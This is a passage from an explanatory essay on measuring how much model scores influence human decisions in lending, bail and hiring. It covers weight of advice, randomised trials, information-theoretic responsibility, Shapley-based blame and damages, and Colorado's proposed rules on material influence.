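More than one measure shows a gap between what language models do and the reasons they give. Freedman and Toni separately asked each model to score how decisive every attribute was, and the highest-scoring attribute matched the formula's main influence 61% of the time, the same as before. The general pattern held when they used other kinds of formula and when they removed attributes to see whether the choices changed. The exact percentage depends on the design, but these experiments don't justify treating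 a model's explanation of a rejection as a record of what caused it.

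## Measuring the model's weight when a person decides

An attribution could pass every fidelity test and still explain only the score of 92, not the officer's decision. It would be the same whether the officer refuses everyone who scores below 110 or never looks at the score.

An analyst could try to measure the score's influence on the officer by fitting a second model that predicts the officer's decisions from the score and the file, then computing attributions for that model. But the score and the file share information. An officer who ignores the score and cares about income will still refuse most low scorers, because income also drives the score. If the analyst lacks some of the information the officer saw, the second model will use the score as a stand-in for it, and the attributions will overstate the score's influence.

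Measuring the model's contribution therefore requires information that ordinary records lack, such as what the officer thought before seeing the score, or how officers decided similar files without one.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study how people use advice have a simple measure for a single judgment:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer first puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, then sees the model's estimate of 20% and settles on 30%. The officer moved 30 of the 40 points between that first estimate and the model's, so the weight is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if the officer had ignored the model and 1 if the officer had adopted its estimate. It can also fall outside that range, as it would if the officer had reacted against the model and finished at 70%, giving a weight of −0.25.

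The measure requires three numbers on the same scale, recorded in the right order. But it gives a figure for one decision by one officer, which an applicant wants and most other methods can't provide.

The model caused the full 30-point drop only if nothing else changed the officer's estimate in the meantime. Someone who has to give a second estimate may reread the bank statements and lower it anyway. A lender could check by asking some officers for a second estimate without showing them the model's. If their estimates drop by 10 points on average, the model probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 points, and the typical weight is closer to 0.5.

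The formula fails when the officer and the model agree from the start, because it then divides by zero. The model's output may still have affected the decision. An officer who privately thought 20% but wasn't sure might have phoned the employer before refusing, and seeing the same figure from the model could make the call seem unnecessary. The formula is almost as unreliable when the two estimates are close. If the officer starts at 22%, sees the model's 20% and ends at 17%, the weight is 2.5, and a few cases like that can dominate an average.

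Most decisions about people are also yes or no, and a weight of 0.75 doesn't mean that the model contributed 75% of a refusal. If the officer approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, any weight above 0.25 would have turned this approval into a refusal. If the officer's minimum is 25%, the applicant gets the loan despite the model's large effect on the estimate. If the officer gives only a first and a final verdict, without estimates, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and it is undefined whenever the first verdict matches the advice.

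An AI can even have two different weights in one decision. Suppose an officer at the Chinese lender plans to approve a loan and still approves it after the AI recommends denial. If the officer had an interest rate of 10% in mind, saw a proposal of 14% and charged 13%, the AI had a weight of 0 on whether to lend and 0.75 on the rate.

The most common obstacle is that nobody recorded the officer's first judgment, because the score and the file appear on the same screen. A lender can have officers write down an estimate before they see the score, but this may change how they decide. They may defend their estimate, or read the file more carefully than they used to. The resulting weights describe the new procedure, so the lender can't apply them to last year's refusals.

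### Withholding the output at random

A lender that can't get first judgments can compare decisions made with the model's output to decisions made without it. The two sets of cases have to be alike, and the surest way to make them alike is to choose at random who sees the output.

Researchers measured how risk scores and a recommendation affected judges' bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money with the court (cash bail) or can go free without a deposit (a signature bond). A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines those scores with local considerations, such as the county's tolerance for risk, and recommends cash bail or a signature bond. The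 judges received the scores and the recommendation in randomly selected hearings.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, called this the first real-world field experiment of its kind. Earlier studies had relied on observational data or on hypothetical cases in surveys. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Because the researchers knew the recommendation even where the judge did not, they could count how often judges agreed with advice they had never seen. Their counts give these rates:

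| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Seeing the formula's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The effect is real but modest, since judges agreed with the formula in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed because the recommendation moved some decisions towards bail and others away from it, so that rate alone would not show the formula's effect.

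Imai and colleagues had also found little overall effect, but they saw tentative signs that the scores made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom the formula rated as risky. The 2026 field experiment with loan evaluators, described earlier, found a similar pattern.

### From the average to one person

A judge who saw a recommendation for cash bail and imposed it might have decided differently without the recommendation. The trial puts only very wide bounds on the probability of this.

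Out of 1,000 such people, 516 get cash bail if the judge sees the recommendation and 433 if the judge doesn't. If all 433 are among the 516, the recommendation changed 83 decisions, or 16% of the 516. But the two groups may not overlap at all, because 567 people would have avoided cash bail without the recommendation, and the 516 could all come from those 567. The recommendation would then have changed all 516 decisions and also spared 433 other people from cash bail. The trial's averages would be the same in both cases, so the probability that the recommendation changed this person's result lies anywhere between 16% and 100%.

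The upper end is hard to believe, because it requires judges to waive bail for hundreds of people in response to advice to impose it. If a recommendation never leads a judge to do the opposite, the answer is exactly 16%, or about 28 of the 173 people in the trial who got cash bail in line with the recommendation, though nobody can identify which 28. The 16% is also uncertain, because a simple calculation gives the underlying difference of 8.3 points a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way.

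A lender with a similar trial could still tell an applicant, "Among people with your recommendation, we think our officers would have decided about one case in six differently without it." That describes a group, but it is much more informative than a statement that an officer considered the score.

### Influence without improvement

Ben-Michael and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the recommendation improved decisions, which is a separate question from how much it contributed to them. Whether it improved them looks impossible to determine, because nobody can observe what a person required to post cash bail would have done if released without it.

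Random assignment gets around the problem. Suppose there are 100 people in each group. Without the recommendation, the judge gives signature bonds to 75, of whom 15 offend. With it, the judge gives them to 74, of whom 13 offend. Let N be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble with a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but it should be the same in both groups. The judge wrongly requires bail from N − 60 people in the first group and N − 61 in the second. Adding the people who offend gives N − 45 errors and N − 48 errors, so the recommendation prevents three errors whatever N is.

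In the real trial, the recommendation had some weight in the judges' decisions but made no significant difference to their error rate. Following the formula without a judge would have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who wouldn't have offended.

### What a lender's own trial would involve

A lender that wanted a good chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 75% would need about 1,250 files with the score and 1,250 without. A bank could easily collect that many, but a landlord with forty flats could not.

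The same officers would probably handle both kinds of file, so they might apply what they learned from the scores to files without one. The measured effect would then be too small. Giving each officer only one kind of file avoids this but requires many more officers. A trial that withholds the score also can't show what would have happened if the score had been 115, which may be the applicant's real question. To find that out, the lender would have to show officers false scores, which it could hardly do with real applications.

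California requires businesses whose systems replace human decision-making to offer either an appeal to a person or a way to opt out and have the decision made through an alternative process, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. Businesses that offer the opt-out will soon be able to compare the two sets of decisions to estimate the system's effect. That comparison could mislead them, because people who expect a bad score have more reason to opt out. The alternative process might therefore refuse a larger share of people even if it treats comparable applicants more generously.

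### Responsibility as a share of information

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the person's part and treat the rest as the machine's. They split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A person, a machine or both may contribute at each stage. They then use information theory to track how much the final result depends on each. In its simplest form, the measure is

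human responsibility = H(Z | A) / H(Z)

Z is the decision and A is everything the automated part contributed. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no decision where one answer has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's contribution.

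Suppose a model recommends refusing half of a lender's applicants, and officers follow 90% of its recommendations of each kind. Before we see a recommendation, approval and refusal are equally likely, so the decision has an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards, the recommended outcome has a 90% chance, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The officers' responsibility is therefore 47%, and the model's is 53%. If officers followed 95% of recommendations, their responsibility would be 29%, and if they followed 75%, it would be 81%.

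The figure is 47% even though officers depart from the model in only one case in ten. Rare departures are hard to predict, so they account for a larger share of the information than of the cases.

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Participants classified items with help from systems of differing quality. The researchers compared three quantities: the responsibility the model predicted for someone who made the best use of the system, the responsibility calculated from what participants did, and participants' own ratings of how responsible they were. The prediction correlated strongly with the other two, except when people who were poor at the task had an excellent system. These people relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than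 was optimal.

That is encouraging evidence that the number corresponds to something people recognise, at least in a laboratory. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes its demonstration of the method as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

The formula is attractive to lenders because it needs only a log of outputs and decisions, but a log alone doesn't show whether an output influenced a decision or merely agreed with it. In the bail trial, the formula assigns the recommendation 17% of the responsibility in hearings where judges saw it. It still assigns 9% in hearings where they didn't, although the recommendation can't have influenced anyone. The 9% arises because the recommendation was based on some of the same facts about each person that the judges used. Douer and Meyer designed the measure for systems where the analyst knows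 how information flows, so they wouldn't apply it to advice that nobody received. A lender that doesn't know whether its officers read the scores can't exclude such cases.

The measure also doesn't distinguish between following the model's recommendations and going against them. An officer who always did the opposite of what the model recommended would have a responsibility of 0, since the recommendation would predict every decision.

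### The judge and the formula as players

To apply the Shapley value, we can treat the person and the model as two players who produce decisions together. This requires four values: the result with both, with the person alone, with the model alone, and with neither. The bail trial provides all but the last. Judges who saw the recommendation imposed cash bail in 25.6% of cases, and judges who didn't see it imposed it in 25.2%. The recommendation formula alone would have imposed it in 35.9%.

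The fourth value has to be assumed, because no court has ever run hearings with neither a judge nor a formula. Suppose everyone would get a signature bond in that case, so the rate of cash bail is 0. The formula then adds 35.9 points if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second. The average is about 18 of the 25.6 points, so the formula's share of the cash bail is 71%.

The trial also showed that withholding the recommendation changed the rate by only 0.4 points. Both figures are correct, but the 71% depends heavily on a system in which the formula decides everything alone, which Dane County doesn't have. If "neither" meant cash bail for everyone, the total to divide would be the 74.4% of cases that avoided it, and the formula's share would be 43%.

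A lender also has to choose what "without the model" and "without the officer" mean. "Without the model" could mean no score, the average score, or the scorecard the lender used ten years ago. "Without the officer" could mean an automatic cut-off or no lending at all. Each choice gives a different percentage, and an applicant whose notice reported only the percentage would not know which choice the lender had made.

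### Blame for a bad result

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study teams whose members act repeatedly towards a shared goal. They define the value of a group within the team as how much better the expected result would have been if its members had acted as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before. This doesn't require imagining the decision without one of its members, such as a hearing with no judge, and it suits an investigation into why a system performs badly.

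They found that the Shapley value can give members the wrong incentive, because someone who improves the team's result may get more blame. Suppose, for example, that a lender's model undervalues self-employed applicants, and the loan officer learns to compensate by approving some of those with low scores. That saves the lender 10 thousand a month. But if the lender fixed the model, the habit would do damage, because the officer would be correcting a fault that no longer existed.

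| Possible savings, in thousands a month | Before the officer adapts | After |
|---|---|---|
| If only the officer did as well as possible | 20 | 10 |
| If only the model did as well as possible | 80 | 40 |
| If both did | 100 | 90 |
| Officer's blame (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |
| Model's blame (Shapley value) | 80 | 60 |

The officer did something useful, yet the officer's blame rose by half. Under the Banzhaf value, the members' blame can also total more than the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both problems but leaves part of the loss unassigned. To use any of these rules, a lender would have to estimate what the best possible officer and the best possible model would have achieved, and people will disagree about that.

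### Dividing damages

In *How to Share Joint Liability*, the economists Dehez and Ferey (2013) show how the Shapley value fits the way courts already divide losses between wrongdoers. They start from the damage that each group of wrongdoers could have caused, and call a judgment acceptable if no group has grounds to object to the amount it must pay.

Suppose a faulty scoring tool and a careless employer together cost a group of rejected job applicants 100 thousand. The tool's fault alone would have cost them 30 thousand and the employer's carelessness alone 50 thousand. The other 20 thousand arises only from the combination. Roughly, a party can object to paying more than the damage that would not have occurred without its fault, which is 50 thousand for the tool's developer and 70 thousand for the employer. Any judgment is therefore acceptable if the developer pays between 30 and 50 thousand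 and the employer pays the rest.

Dehez and Ferey prove that the acceptable judgments are the ones that weighted Shapley values produce. A weighted Shapley value divides the joint 20 thousand in proportion to weights instead of equally, and the weights can represent how badly each party behaved. If the employer's conduct was three times as bad as the developer's, the developer pays 35 thousand and the employer pays 65 thousand. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that this matches an influential American restatement of the law, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

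The method works well here because most of the damage can be attributed to one party or the other before anyone considers blame. It works less well for a single refusal. If the refusal required both the low score and the officer's no, neither alone would have caused any damage, so every division from 0–100 to 100–0 is acceptable and the weights alone determine the split. If either was enough, the loss would still have occurred had one of them been absent, so both parties can object to paying anything and no division is acceptable. Ferey and Dehez address such cases in a separate article, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), and use the ordinary Shapley value to assess each party's causal contribution.

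There may be a practical argument for assigning shares. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers*, ask which test of causation gives people the best reasons to take care. They find that the usual test, whether the harm would have happened but for someone's act, can lead to a stable outcome in which several parties take an inefficient level of care. Shapley apportionment gives optimal incentives when the parties act at the same time. A model and an officer act one after the other, so this finding may not apply to them. Shapley apportionment, like other rules for assigning shares, is also better suited to a court than to a refusal notice.

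### What counts as evidence in Colorado

Deployers in Colorado need to know which of these measurements would satisfy the state. The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The rules were not yet final in early December, and a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

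The adopted text presumes material influence if the system produced a score, rank or similar output about the person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. The August draft had also required the output to be consistent with the outcome. That condition seems to have been dropped, because inconsistency between the decision and the output is now one of the grounds a deployer can use to rebut the presumption. Crenshaw had objected to the condition, but he wanted a narrower trigger, and the adopted trigger also covers decisions that disagree with the output.

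The bail trial gives some idea of how often a presumption based on agreement would be wrong. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 716 cases. If the recommendation never pushed judges toward the opposite decision, it changed the result in about 49 of those cases, or 7%. The presumption would then have been wrong in the other 93%, though no one could have told from the court's records which cases those were.

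As Staney quotes it, the evidence that can rebut the presumption is mostly what Standard 2 listed: an independent review, authority and expertise. The deployer can now also show that the reviewer had the time reasonably necessary for the review. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

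None of this supplies a number for any of the formulas above. The time an officer has a file open is the most useful addition, but it is better evidence against a deployer than for one. If a file takes ten minutes to read, an officer who had it open for forty seconds didn't review it, but one who had it open for ten minutes could still have decided based on the score in the first ten seconds.

A judgment recorded before the output became available is the evidence closest to a measurement. The Colorado Department of Law had listed such a record only under Standard 1, the version it rejected. The record supplies the "initial" term in the weight of advice. If an officer writes "refuse, employer's letter looks forged", then sees the 92 and refuses, the record shows that the score wasn't needed for the refusal. If the officer writes "approve" and then refuses, the score probably influenced the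 decision. A deployer could presumably still offer such a note as proof of an independent review, and it would be stronger evidence than a certificate of the officer's expertise.

A randomised trial can estimate how often a model changes decisions, but the rules concern its effect on a particular decision. Even if a lender proved that withholding scores changes only 2% of its officers' decisions, an applicant could argue that hers was one of them.

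The rules may produce useful data by accident. A person who is turned down can ask for human reconsideration, and Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in that review. Each review is therefore a second decision on the same file, made without the model's help. If reviewers reversed 30% of refusals, that would suggest the first decision-makers relied on the output or were careless. The comparison would be imperfect because only some people ask for a review and the reviewer has access to the principal factors behind the output. But a deployer could compare reversal rates between refusals that agreed with the output and refusals that contradicted it.

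### When the output decides what the reviewer sees

All these methods assume that the person has a view of the case, which the model then changes. But the model often acts earlier, by selecting which cases the person sees. For example, an employer with 500 applicants may have a system pass the top 20 to a manager, who reads those carefully and never opens the rest.

Only the model assessed the application of the person in 300th place, so in one sense its contribution was total. But what would have happened without the model depends on what would have replaced it. Suppose the manager would have invited 24% of the screened-out applicants to interview after reading their files. If the manager would otherwise have read all 500 files, the screen took away the applicant's roughly 24% chance of an interview. If the manager had time for only 20 files and would have picked them at random, the applicant's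 file had a 4% chance of being read, so the screen took away only about a 1% chance of an interview.

The employer could find the 24% by experiment, adding a few randomly chosen rejected files to each pile without marking them and counting how often the manager invites those people. The manager would have a little more to read, but the employer would get information that records of the usual process don't contain.

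For the 20 candidates on the shortlist, a record of the manager's first judgment no longer proves that the judgment was independent of the model. Even if the manager writes down an opinion of each candidate before seeing any scores, and the weight of advice is 0 for all of them, that measures only how the scores affected the manager's judgment after the shortlist was made.

Colorado's August notice already partly addressed this. Its presumption also applied to an output "used to screen data made available to the decision-maker", and Standard 1 covered whether the decision-maker had seen the primary evidence or only the output. But according to the notice, the law excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. These tools can screen a file as effectively as a ranking does, because a summary leaves things out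 and routing determines who reads what.

Suppose the applicant's bank statements show three missed rent payments, and her file also contains a letter from the landlord explaining that they were the landlord's mistake. A summarising tool mentions the payments but omits the letter. The officer, who has the time, authority and expertise to decide, reads the summary and writes "refuse" before seeing the score of 92. The score doesn't change that judgment, and the officer refuses the loan. The lender could discover that the summary led to the refusal only by giving some officers the full file and comparing their decisions with those of officers who saw the summary.
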